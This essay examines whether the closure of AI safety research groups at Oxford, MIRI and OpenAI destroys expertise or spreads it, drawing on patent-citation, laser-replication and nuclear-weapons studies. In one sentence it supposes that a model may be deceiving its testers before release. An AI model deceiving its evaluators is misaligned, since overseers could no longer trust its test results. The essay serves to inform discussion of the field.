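# Do AI safety group closures destroy knowledge or redistribute it?

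## Which AI safety groups have closed, and what losing their knowledge would mean

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. University institutes, nonprofits, government bodies and teams inside AI companies do this research, and most of these groups are small. Several of the best known have closed since 2024. Some people in the field say these closures destroy irreplaceable expertise. Others say researchers take most of what they know to their next jobs and leave much of the rest in papers, code and forum posts. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests which view is right.

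A closure here means that a research group stops existing as a unit, whether its members lose their jobs, quit or move to other teams. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published their own explanations of their closures. The public record for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is less complete. It consists of one departing manager's message to his colleagues and journalism, chiefly Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. For the most recent case, Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disputes.

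| Date | Group | Its work | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Big-picture questions about humanity's future, including extinction risks, AI safety and AI governance | The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising from 2020, then declined to renew the remaining contracts | Future of Humanity Institute |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Ways to control AI systems much more capable than people | Both leaders left; OpenAI moved the work into its research teams | Axios |
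| End of June 2024 | Agent foundations team, MIRI | Mathematical theory of how goal-directed agents reason and decide | MIRI and the team parted; the researchers planned to continue independently | MIRI |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team, OpenAI | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; OpenAI spread the members among other teams | Brundage's message to colleagues |
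| February 2026 (date of the report) | Mission Alignment team, OpenAI | Promotion of the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams | Platformer |
| End of July 2026 (OpenAI denies it) | Preparedness team, OpenAI | Assessment of whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, and ways to contain them | Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, subject by subject | Constantin |

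An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, that the company had not disbanded the Preparedness team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement but called it a disbandment. Whether it counts as a closure depends on whether those people still work as one group, which neither account makes clear. The reported change came within weeks of a larger one. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, was leaving.

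Google, by contrast, is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. They may be right, but the team is moving together, so this is not a closure.

### What a research group knows

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal activity. A hypothetical team of five has spent two years building a detector that uses this activity to flag answers a language model represents as false.

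Their *codified knowledge* is whatever they have written down well enough for an outsider to use, such as three papers and a public code repository. A graduate student on another continent can download the detector and run it.

The team spent four months on a simpler method before the one in their second paper. It looked excellent until they tried it on larger models, where it failed. The false statements in their training data happened to be shorter than the true ones, and the detector had learnt to measure length. This is an *unwritten result*, a finding that someone could state but nobody wrote down. Most unwritten results are failed attempts or reasons for dropping an approach. Two sentences would have been enough to record this one, but the team never wrote them because the failure didn't produce a paper and everyone who needed to know already knew.

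One of the five can read a page of flagged sentences and usually tell whether a new detector has found falsehood or some accident of phrasing. She can explain her reasons to a colleague, but the explanation doesn't enable the colleague to do the same. Her skill is *tacit knowledge*, which is what people can do or judge but have not put into words, or cannot. When a group closes, a careful exit interview would save an unwritten result, such as the story about sentence length, but probably not her ability to spot bad detectors. A newcomer would have to learn that by working next to her.

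The five members also have *team-specific knowledge*, which rests on shared habits and a division of labour, and which none of them can use alone. One member builds the test data, another trains the detectors, a third tries to break every result before the team shares it, and all of them have learnt how far to trust each other's hunches. Each could take a better job elsewhere, forget nothing, and still be unable to produce the next paper as quickly as before.

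Real groups rarely describe this last sort of knowledge, so FHI's final report is unusual. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, captions a photograph of the seminar room by calling its whiteboards the institute's "shared brains". He was a researcher there almost from the start, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He also tries to codify how the institute worked, for anyone who wants to build another. It tolerated eccentrics, held hardly any planning meetings, and gave short contracts, of which it offered to extend perhaps 30%. But he quotes a colleague who doubts that such a recipe would help. The colleague thinks the institute depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would be practising a cargo cult.

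### How a group ends, and what that puts at risk

When a whole institute closes, as FHI did, its published work is in little danger because libraries keep the journals and academic books in which it appeared. Researchers take their own tacit knowledge with them. It is less clear how the habits they shared would survive, and at FHI those had been eroding for years. Sandberg says FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. After the freeze of 2020, lead researchers and much of the younger cohort left, so comparing the field just before and just after FHI closed on 16 April 2024 would miss most of the dispersal. FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, did leave as a group, however, and became an independent organisation in 2021, presumably with its working habits intact.

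When a company dissolves a team and reassigns its members, it keeps their tacit knowledge, at least for a while, but breaks up the division of labour. Unwritten results are also at more risk than they would be at a university, because company researchers publish less freely. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, who described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish about the risks of AGI. Brundage gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI. If a finding exists only in internal documents and the memories of people who now work on something else, outsiders cannot tell that it is missing.

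Staff who are reassigned may still leave later. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety remained, though he added that some of these had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His figure covers more people than the Superalignment team, and it is one former employee's count. Brundage arranged for some AGI Readiness projects to pass to the Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team about sixteen months later and made Achiam its "chief futurist", and by August 2026 he had left the company, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. At each handover, people may forget to pass on details that the next team needs.

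MIRI's case is different again, because the employer gave up on a programme and its researchers left. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the agent foundations team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as a separate group that was legally and financially part of MIRI but had its own restricted funding, and decided against both. The researchers may well stay in touch and keep their skills, and they don't need a company lawyer's approval to publish. But they lose their salaries and the institutional reason to continue. The danger is that the research direction stalls, getting little or no further work until the people who understood it have spent years doing something else. MIRI gave lack of time as the reason for its pessimism and reported no flaw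 in the mathematics, so a newcomer should not read the decision as a refutation.

Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, in June 2026 and parted with them about four months later, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. A Meta spokesperson attributed the split to differences in working approach. Four months is hardly long enough to build much team-specific knowledge at a new employer, and the founders already had their own knowledge when they joined.

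### Loss, redistribution and "irreplaceable"

For this question, a closure should be judged by its effect on the whole field's knowledge, not from the point of view of the organisation that carried it out. Knowledge is *lost* if nobody in the field can use it after the closure without working it out again, and *redistributed* if other people or organisations hold it and it stays usable in the field.

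If the five interpretability researchers scatter, two to a rival company, one to a government institute and two to a university, their old employer loses nearly all their knowledge, but the field loses only what the five could do together and whatever each of them fails to pass on. If all five instead stay and work on a shopping assistant, the employer loses nobody, yet in three years the field may have lost the story about sentence length altogether. Constantin's observation that nobody on the Preparedness team seems to have lost a job is therefore weak evidence about whether knowledge was lost or kept.

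If one OpenAI employee still knows a secret result and can use it, the field has not lost it under this definition, even though researchers everywhere else would have to rediscover it. They would have had to do that before the closure too. The closure causes a loss only when that employee stops doing this work or forgets the result.

Calling a group's expertise irreplaceable can mean that nobody could ever work it out again. Very little research is irreplaceable in that sense, because other teams can rediscover what one team learned about neural networks. The exceptions involve something that no longer exists, such as measurements on a model whose weights the developer has deleted.

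More often, people who say a closure destroys knowledge probably mean that nobody could work it out again before someone needs it. Whether that is true depends on the deadline and the *reconstruction cost*, which is the time, labour and money needed to work out the lost knowledge again. Spending four months rediscovering the sentence-length problem is a nuisance if the detector has to work in ten years, but serious if a company must decide this quarter whether to release a model that may be deceiving its testers. In 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve its problem, which left little time to repeat work.

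But the deadline is disputed. Kokotajlo believed in 2024 that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, while Goldman listed Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among research leaders who thought the safety community's fears were overblown and AGI was decades away. Two people could therefore agree on what knowledge a closure had lost but disagree on whether it could be replaced in time. A short deadline can also weaken the case for keeping a team. Soares and Yudkowsky expected little time and concluded that agent foundations would not produce useful results before it ran out. If they were right, losing that knowledge would matter less, even though it would be slow to rebuild.

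### Who believes what

The strongest argument that closures destroy knowledge is that what makes a research group valuable is lost when its members disperse. Papers record what worked, but they leave out the dead ends and the researchers' sense of which problems are worth a year's effort, and they can't replace a colleague who notices mistakes. This matters most where a field has no settled method. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, recalled in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he wanted people able to work where there was not yet a clear methodology or paradigm. Few people can do that, fewer have learnt to do it together, and a field with a deadline may not have the chance to bring them together again. Sandberg's anonymous colleague comes closest to holding this view outright, and Sandberg himself thinks the institute could have achieved far more had it survived.

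Much of the alarm over closures is about priorities and power, and it could be justified even if no knowledge was lost. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained when he left that safety had taken second place to products and that the company had not devoted enough computing power to the problem. The critics Axios cited in 2024 wanted dedicated teams because such teams secure resources and a voice in decisions. MIRI found the Superalignment closure extremely concerning as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took safety.

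The best argument for redistribution is that a research group's dispersal can mean its work has succeeded. Sandberg describes FHI as taking up neglected topics, showing that progress on them was possible and then handing them to others. Its closing statement points to AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres that now pursue topics once confined to a single precarious institution. People may even do more after leaving a bad host institution. Sandberg reports that FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, after the funder and the university had both approved it. He adds that organisations can outlive their purpose and tie up resources that newer ones could use better. OpenAI, Google and Meta have made a similar argument, defending reorganisations on the ground that safety work belongs throughout a company and not in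 an isolated team.

Sandberg's colleague partly belongs in this camp too, because they think FHI's intellectual culture has spread through wider networks. But Sandberg concedes that many of the institute's successors do not resemble it or have different goals. This is a real weakness in the argument, since research on a topic can flourish in many places even as one group's approach to it disappears.

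The organisations that closed these groups have claimed that the knowledge would be redistributed. OpenAI said so of Superalignment, Oxford University said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to carry on FHI's work, and MIRI announced that its departing team would continue independently. An organisation that has just closed a group has an obvious reason to say this, and nobody can check the claim at the time. FHI's staff made the same claim about their institute, and theirs is somewhat more persuasive because they had no wish to excuse Oxford, although people who have given years to an institute also have reason to believe in its legacy.

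Press claims of loss are no better supported. Constantin wrote of the Preparedness team, "What changed is that no single team now holds the whole picture." If true, that would be a loss of team-specific knowledge, which is a plausible worry. But the article doesn't identify anything the team's members worked out together before July 2026 that they can no longer work out, which would be needed to show such a loss. The Next Web also later acknowledged that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

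## Whether published work is still used after its makers close

The redistribution view starts from the claim that others can use a published result without the people who produced it. If the five interpretability researchers disband, the graduate student on another continent can still read their papers and run their detector.

The rival claim is that readers often need more than the document. Suppose the student finds that the detector works on small models but fails on a large one. While the team exists, she can email its members or see what they do next. If they drop the method without comment in their fourth paper, she can guess that it was a dead end, but if they extend it to larger models, she knows to keep trying. Management researchers use the term *template* for a working group that others can watch or question while building on its published results. A closure can remove the template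 even if all the group's publications survive.

The template idea has some direct support from inside companies. In *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, Jensen and Szulanski (2007) followed three successive attempts to transfer practices within Rank Xerox over eight years. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, top management backed all three equally, but only the first and third succeeded. Szulanski attributed the second's failure mainly to the lack of a template. These were colleagues at one company who presumably wanted to help each other, so we can't infer much about strangers reading papers.

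### What happened to disk-drive patents

The best evidence comes from Hoetker and Agarwal's (2007) study of hard disk drive makers, *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, which examined whether competitors kept using a company's patents after it left the industry. This is a demanding test of the template argument because patents are already written down and public. If readers needed only the document, the company's exit should make no difference to whether they used it.

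Hoetker and Agarwal studied 57 companies that made disk drives between 1977 and 1997 and held at least one relevant patent. Forty of them left the industry. The study excluded companies that another firm had acquired, since an acquired business may well carry on. Hoetker and Agarwal counted how many later patents from other companies cited each of 5,179 patents in each year until 1999, which gave them 43,161 observations, each covering one patent in one year. They chose disk drives partly because the market was unstable but the underlying technology stayed fairly stable, so companies with good engineering still failed and their patents did not quickly become obsolete.

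While they were still in business, companies that later closed received about as many citations per patent as surviving companies for patents of the same age. Citations to a company's patents dropped after it closed. In each of the first 11 years of a patent's life, patents whose owners had already closed received 18 to 40% fewer citations than survivors' patents.

However, average citations to the departed companies' patents stayed detectably above zero for 20 years, and the gap closed among the older patents. Prairietek made disk drives for only five years, yet one of its patents received 106 citations in the eight years between the company's exit and 1999. The 11 and 20 years are both counted from the patent application, not the exit, so they do not show that a company's influence lasts for 20 years after it closes. Even a small number of citations could also keep the average above zero.

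Hoetker and Agarwal's full statistical model gives a much smaller fall in citations than the raw comparison. For a patent with average characteristics, exit reduced citations by 0.05 a year, which is 9% of the average of about 0.55.

They do not reconcile the two figures, but there are good reasons for the figures to differ. The raw gap is between different patents from different companies. If a patent is two years old and its owner has already gone, the company must have applied for it in its last two years, perhaps when money was short and its best engineers were leaving. The survivors' two-year-old patents came from healthier companies. The model gives each company its own baseline and adjusts for the year of application, the number of inventors and how actively the company had been patenting.

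The model also covers more of each patent's life than the figure of 18 to 40%, which describes only the first 11 years. The model includes the late years, when the gap had closed, and the first few, when exit seemed to raise citations slightly. Hoetker and Agarwal attribute that early rise to patent examiners, who can add citations to applications that competitors haven't yet seen.

The 9% is therefore the better estimate of exit's own effect, but it is imprecise. In the simplest version of the model, which assumes that exit has the same effect whatever the patent's age, the fall is about 6%. That result passes a one-tailed significance test, which checks only for a fall, but the published fit statistics imply that it would have failed the stricter two-tailed test. The evidence is stronger in the fuller version, which lets the effect vary with the patent's age and characteristics.

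Even if the 9% figure were precise, it would mean that fewer people built on the patents, not that the knowledge was lost, because anyone could still read them. But the study leaves out what was probably the largest change. It counts only citations by other companies, and on average 16% of the citations in these patents were to the same company's earlier patents. When a company left, that follow-up work largely stopped. Hoetker and Agarwal had good reason to exclude self-citations, since a company that has gone cannot cite itself and counting them would have inflated the effect on outsiders. But when a research group closes, the field loses the group's future papers as well as some readers of its past ones, and in a field as small as AI safety the group may have been the most active reader of its own work.

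### Which patents lost most

If the template argument is right, a company's exit should do the most harm where outsiders most need to see how the company works. Hoetker and Agarwal tested this using four characteristics of patents, and the results for three of them matched the prediction.

Patents from older companies lost more citations. Hoetker and Agarwal reasoned that an older company has built up more routines that outsiders can't see. A company's age made no detectable difference while it was active, but after it left, each extra year of age when it applied for a patent reduced that patent's citations by about another 5%. This estimate would imply that patents from companies much younger than the average of 14 years lost no citations. That is hard to reconcile with the raw gap, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

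Patents that built on the company's own earlier inventions also lost more citations. While the company was active, its competitors cited these patents as readily as any others. The model implies that after the exit, a patent citing only its owner's earlier patents received about 30% fewer citations than one citing none of them, beyond any difference between the two before the exit.

Most surprisingly, each extra inventor raised a patent's expected citations by 3.4% while the company was active but lowered them by 1.6% afterwards. A patent with five inventors would therefore have gone from about 14% more expected citations than a lone inventor's patent to about 6% fewer. If individuals carried the knowledge with them, patents with many inventors should have kept their citations best, because more people who understood them would have moved to competitors when the company closed.

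Hoetker and Agarwal conclude that large teams hold knowledge in how their members work together, and that competitors do not get this team-specific knowledge by hiring one or two members. However, they studied only patents and did not observe the teams.

Disk-drive engineers also changed employers unusually often. If an engineer moved to a competitor and cited her old company's patent there, Hoetker and Agarwal counted the citation as an outsider's. They ignored self-citations, so a company's exit should have turned some citations they ignored into citations they counted. Total citations by other companies fell anyway, which suggests either that few engineers moved or that their moves did not make up for what outsiders could no longer observe.

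Hoetker and Agarwal expected outsiders to struggle more with patents that drew on many fields. The range of fields was the one characteristic with no detectable effect in their main model, though they did find an effect in an alternative specification. They note that disk-drive patents drew on a narrower range of fields than patents in general, so the test may have been weak. It therefore remains unclear whether range matters in AI safety, where a single paper may combine machine learning with philosophy or economics.

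### When a company closes only one line of work

Nineteen of the 40 companies stayed in business after they stopped making disk drives. They are the closest match in the study to a company such as OpenAI dissolving one team, because the employer and many of its staff remain but the group's work ends. Disk-drive patenting at these companies fell by 93%, and 13 never patented in the area again.

Hoetker and Agarwal repeated their analysis on only the diversified companies, comparing those that left disk drives with those that stayed. In the simplest model, exit reduced citations by about 9%, against 6% for the whole sample. Patents from older companies, inward-looking patents and patents with more inventors again lost more citations.

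The paper presents this as a check on the main result, but it isn't an independent one, because diversified companies filed so many patents that they supply about 85% of all the observations. The main result is therefore mostly about large companies with several businesses, and it provides little evidence about small specialists that shut down completely. This makes the paper more relevant to OpenAI's closures than its title suggests, and less relevant to FHI's.

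The comparison with disk drive companies is still imperfect, because a company that had left the industry had little reason to keep improving its drives. If OpenAI's reassigned researchers keep publishing on the same problems, outsiders can still follow their work. If those researchers move to unrelated products or stop publishing, outsiders lose the template they could learn from, even though everyone is still employed.

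### Other explanations for the fall

Citations to the patents of companies that left may have fallen because those companies had worse technology. Their patents' equal citation rates before exit count against this, as does the patents' similarity to those of survivors in features such as the number of inventors. But the companies themselves differed more. Diversified companies that survived had filed 15.7 disk-drive patents a year, against 5.9 for those that left, and among the specialists the figures were 8.1 and 1.6. Hoetker and Agarwal report these differences as statistically insignificant, but with only 17 survivors in total, even a large difference could fail the test. Their better argument is that they measured a change, and competitors should have neglected a weak company's patents from the start, not only after it left. This argument doesn't rule out the possibility that a company's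 last patents were its worst.

Citations also fell for patents owned by the diversified companies, which still existed and could defend them. This counts against another possible explanation, that competitors became less afraid of being sued. American inventors must by law list the earlier work they know about, and they may be less careful if the owner of that work has disappeared.

Serrano and Ziedonis, in *How Redeployable are Patent Assets?*, found that most patents from failed start-ups sold quickly and stayed in force long afterwards. The sample was 1,766 patents from 285 start-ups that closed between 1988 and 2008, and other companies eventually bought about 70% of them, according to a summary by ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank. These sales are weak evidence that knowledge survives a closure, because a buyer may want the right to sue over a patent and have no interest in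 the technology.

Competitors may also have read a company's exit as a sign that its technology was no good. Hoetker and Agarwal admit that they cannot rule this out as a cause of the average fall. They argue, fairly convincingly, that bad news about a company should hurt all its patents equally, whereas the actual fall depended on how each patent had come about. Outsiders had cited inward-looking patents as often as any others until the company left, which makes it less likely that they then judged those patents especially harshly.

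The cause of a fall in citations is harder to identify in AI safety than in other fields because the closing organisation sometimes publishes its verdict on the research. If citations to MIRI's work on agent foundations have fallen since 2024, that may be mostly because MIRI's stated pessimism put readers off, rather than because there was no team left to ask.

### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the disk-drive study in another industry. The most useful later work is about the deaths of individual inventors. In *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück (2023) collected 1,621 American patents on which exactly one inventor died between application and grant and at least one surviving co-inventor lived in another city. They compared citations from the area around the dead inventor's home with citations from the areas around the surviving co-inventors'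 homes.

This design avoids most of the problems in the disk-drive study. Both counts refer to the same patent, so poor technology, fear of lawsuits and bad publicity cannot easily explain a difference between them. Balsmeier and colleagues found 26% fewer citations from within 20 miles of the dead inventor. Only 19% of citations come from within that distance, so they estimate that one death reduces a patent's total citations by about 5%. When the nearest living co-inventor was at least 500 miles away, the local drop was 71%, which would be about 13% of all citations. They found no significant effect beyond 60 miles in the full sample.

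A document, even a patent, is used more when someone nearby can explain it, but most of its use doesn't depend on that person being nearby. A closure should also do less harm than an inventor's death. Balsmeier and colleagues expect a smaller loss when an inventor has moved away but can still be reached by email, phone or video, as most researchers can after their group closes. However, the disk-drive engineers were also alive and reachable, and citations to their patents still fell. If both studies are right, part of what a template provides comes from the working group and not from any one member.

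### What a citation can show

All these results treat a citation as a sign of use. This is reasonable for patents, though rough, because applicants have a legal duty to disclose earlier work and examiners check for it. But when an examiner adds a citation, the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent, so some citations show similarity rather than influence. The result for dead inventors still holds when Balsmeier and colleagues count only the citations that examiners added, so it probably does not come from inventors' social or strategic habits.

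People follow only custom when they cite sources in research papers and forum posts. They cite work they have barely read, out of courtesy or because everyone else does. They also pick up ideas from comment threads and use them for years without remembering the source.

Mourning can also raise citations. *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) compares papers by 720 leading life scientists who died prematurely with similar papers by scientists who were still alive. After a death, the dead scientist's papers received more citations than the matched papers for up to ten years. The main reason seems to be that colleagues promoted the work through obituaries and other memorials. The papers that had attracted the least attention before the death gained the most.

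This is the opposite of the disk-drive result, and it is a reason to be wary of judging a closure by academic citations. FHI has admirers too, so citations to its papers could rise after its closure without anyone using them more, or hold steady while serious use declined.

Counting papers on a closed group's old topic would be a worse measure of whether its work is still used. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that when an eminent life scientist died, collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published considerably more. The outsiders drew on a different body of earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A topic can therefore grow after a group closes while the group's own results go unused, and this can be good for the topic.

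### How far this carries over to AI safety

Closure probably does less harm to the work of groups that published openly than to that of the firms in the disk-drive study. Patents establish ownership, and their owners have little reason to help competitors understand them, whereas AI safety researchers usually want others to build on their papers. A forum thread may also preserve the objections a later reader would raise and the author's replies, which provides in writing part of what a template offers. This helps less with the work of company teams, which publish more selectively.

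Continued use of a paper may depend more on whether its authors still answer questions than on whether their group still exists. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an attempt to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS programme, gives what appears to be a result of the same attempt. When the original authors helped, 85% of the results could be reproduced, compared with only 4% when they didn't respond.

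The difference is enormous, but much of it may not be due to the help. Authors who know their results are sound have more reason to answer an email, as the NeurIPS report points out, and large replication projects in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. But if a modest part of the difference is real, then after a closure the student most needs a former team member who has the time and permission to reply. FHI's former staff can presumably answer questions about their papers, but someone who has left OpenAI may not be free to discuss the unpublished experiments behind a published paper.

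Public code only partly replaces the people who wrote it. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that running the authors' own code on their own data proves little if nobody can get the same result independently. Its examples are word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, and Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. In both cases, it argues, the released code did not help people understand the method, or even delayed that understanding. The student who can run the detector may still not know why it works, and she would need to know that before trusting it on a new model.

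AI also changes much faster than basic disk-drive technology did, so a fall in citations is more likely to mean the work is out of date. A paper on a safety technique for the language models of 2023 may lose its readers by 2026 because the models have changed, even if its authors still work together. More theoretical work, such as MIRI's, should age more slowly, which would make a fall in its use easier to attribute to the closure. But MIRI also announced its doubts, and those could explain a fall too.

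For these reasons, the 9% figure should not be applied to any AI safety group. The pattern behind it may carry over better, and it suggests that the published work most at risk comes from long-established groups that built mainly on their own earlier results and wrote in large teams. FHI was nearly 19 years old when it closed, whereas the Superalignment team had existed for about a year and had little time to develop habits or a vocabulary that outsiders could not follow. It is also too early to look for the effect in citation counts, because citations to disk-drive patents peaked about four years after the application, and the papers these groups published in their final months are not yet that old.

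## Failed attempts and research judgement that were never written down

People often call both unwritten results and research judgement "tacit knowledge", although the two are different. A standard definition encourages this. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of Edinburgh University, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

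The brackets don't distinguish between two kinds of unwritten knowledge. An exit interview could save the five interpretability researchers' story about sentence length, but it probably couldn't save one member's knack for spotting bad detectors. The classic studies of tacit knowledge mix the two kinds, so they need careful reading before anyone applies them to a closure.

### Learning to build a laser

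*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had the laser running in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at each. He later visited the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The case was convenient because success was easy to recognise by whether the laser worked. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

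Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser to work from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learnt from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

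Several different things went wrong in these attempts, and only some of them had to do with skill, so the case may be weaker evidence that closures destroy knowledge than it looks. It looks strong because, if every laboratory with a working laser had shut in 1971, the literature would apparently not have been enough to build another.

The most expensive failure concerned the electrodes. One laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had made the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration would have saved about six months and £2,000. Nobody had written down that rough electrodes were good enough, although anyone who knew it could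 have put it in a letter.

Some scientists also withheld information on purpose. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about the details that mattered. Collins blames competition between the universities for most of the scientists' failure to help each other.

An exit interview could not have recovered everything, though. One laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

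AI safety researchers have an advantage here, because a public code repository records most of the settings behind a result, including those whose importance the researchers never noticed, though not the settings they tried and abandoned.

Collins warns that he chose an unusually favourable case for his argument, because the field was new and the skill went into making a visible object. He also accepts that someone could have reinvented the laser without reading anything about it. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

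### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took the argument much further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They studied the history of the bomb and interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learnt it, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. Rebuilding them would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

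Part of their case is that the original physicists badly underestimated the job. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the future director of Los Alamos thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. In April 1943, a lecturer could explain the bomb's basic idea to the first recruits, but the technical staff still grew to around 3,000 because they had to learn such things as how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

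The rest of the evidence comes from other countries' attempts to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* says Soviet designers simply tried to reproduce it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also began by trying to copy the design, with help from scientists who had worked on the original. It too took longer than the Americans, and it ended up with a significantly different bomb.

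Missing know-how explains only part of these delays. The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have been slow even with all the tacit knowledge. The British delay is harder to explain, because Britain had some of the people as well as the ideas. But Los Alamos had given its recruits narrow tasks, so perhaps each visitor brought home only part of what the laboratory's staff knew.

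Livermore is a cleaner comparison because it was in the same country. Dennis says in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when the laboratory opened in 1952, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion didn't bring down the tower holding the device. However, the tests failed partly because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials.

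People without experience do much better if they only have to produce a design. MacKenzie mentions reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT drafted roughly feasible weapon designs from unclassified documents. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a secret test of the same possibility, in which Livermore gave the task to three young physicists it had chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. MIRI's agent foundations research is more like these paper designs than a working bomb, since nobody needs a factory to recover a lost proof. They would still need to know which theorem was worth proving.

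The judgement that weapons designers describe is probably the closest parallel to what people fear losing in AI safety. The designers use computer programs of up to a million lines, which they check against past test results, but they were emphatic that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Dennis says that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

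But Dennis thinks a weapons programme that lacked tacit knowledge could still go ahead. He thinks having to rebuild that knowledge would make the programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

### What MIRI tried in private

Outsiders had trouble learning from MIRI's failures long before its agent foundations team left. By September 2022, Nicholas Kross, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), was complaining that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, whether it had worked, or how MIRI found out. Yudkowsky had pointed to some papers on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) and labelled them failures, but Kross knew of no detailed account of why MIRI's approaches had failed.

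Kross thought this left other researchers to repeat MIRI's mistakes or take its conclusions on trust. It might also discourage them from suggesting strange ideas, because they would imagine that MIRI had already tried them, failed and never written it up. If so, a hidden failure can do more harm than a published one, because a researcher who reads why a method failed may see a way around the problem, but one who hears only a rumour that someone tried it doesn't know what the problem was.

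Kross made the complaint while the team still existed, so the closure cannot have caused the problem. But a closure can end the chance that the group would later have released its findings to outsiders.

That chance may matter a good deal. The Canadian laboratory kept its laser secret for two years, then announced it, published details and welcomed visitors from around the world. Outsiders can also ask questions of a group that still exists. Even the more guarded physicists in Collins's study answered direct questions, and a researcher deciding whether to spend a year on an idea might learn enough from a hesitant reply.

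A closure could even make release more likely. Nobody wrote down the sentence-length story because everyone who needed it already knew it. That stops being true when the five researchers take jobs in different places. One of them may then explain it to her new colleagues, or publish it to have something to show for those four months. But she has to do this while she remembers the details, and her old employer has to allow it.

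In the comments on Kross's post, one reader called secrecy about alignment research "just crazy", because publication would let outsiders contribute and AI companies use the results. Another thought a large, informal network would do better on such a hard problem than a small secret group. If they are right, most of the damage came from the secrecy, and when a secretive group closes, the rest of the field loses little that it was using.

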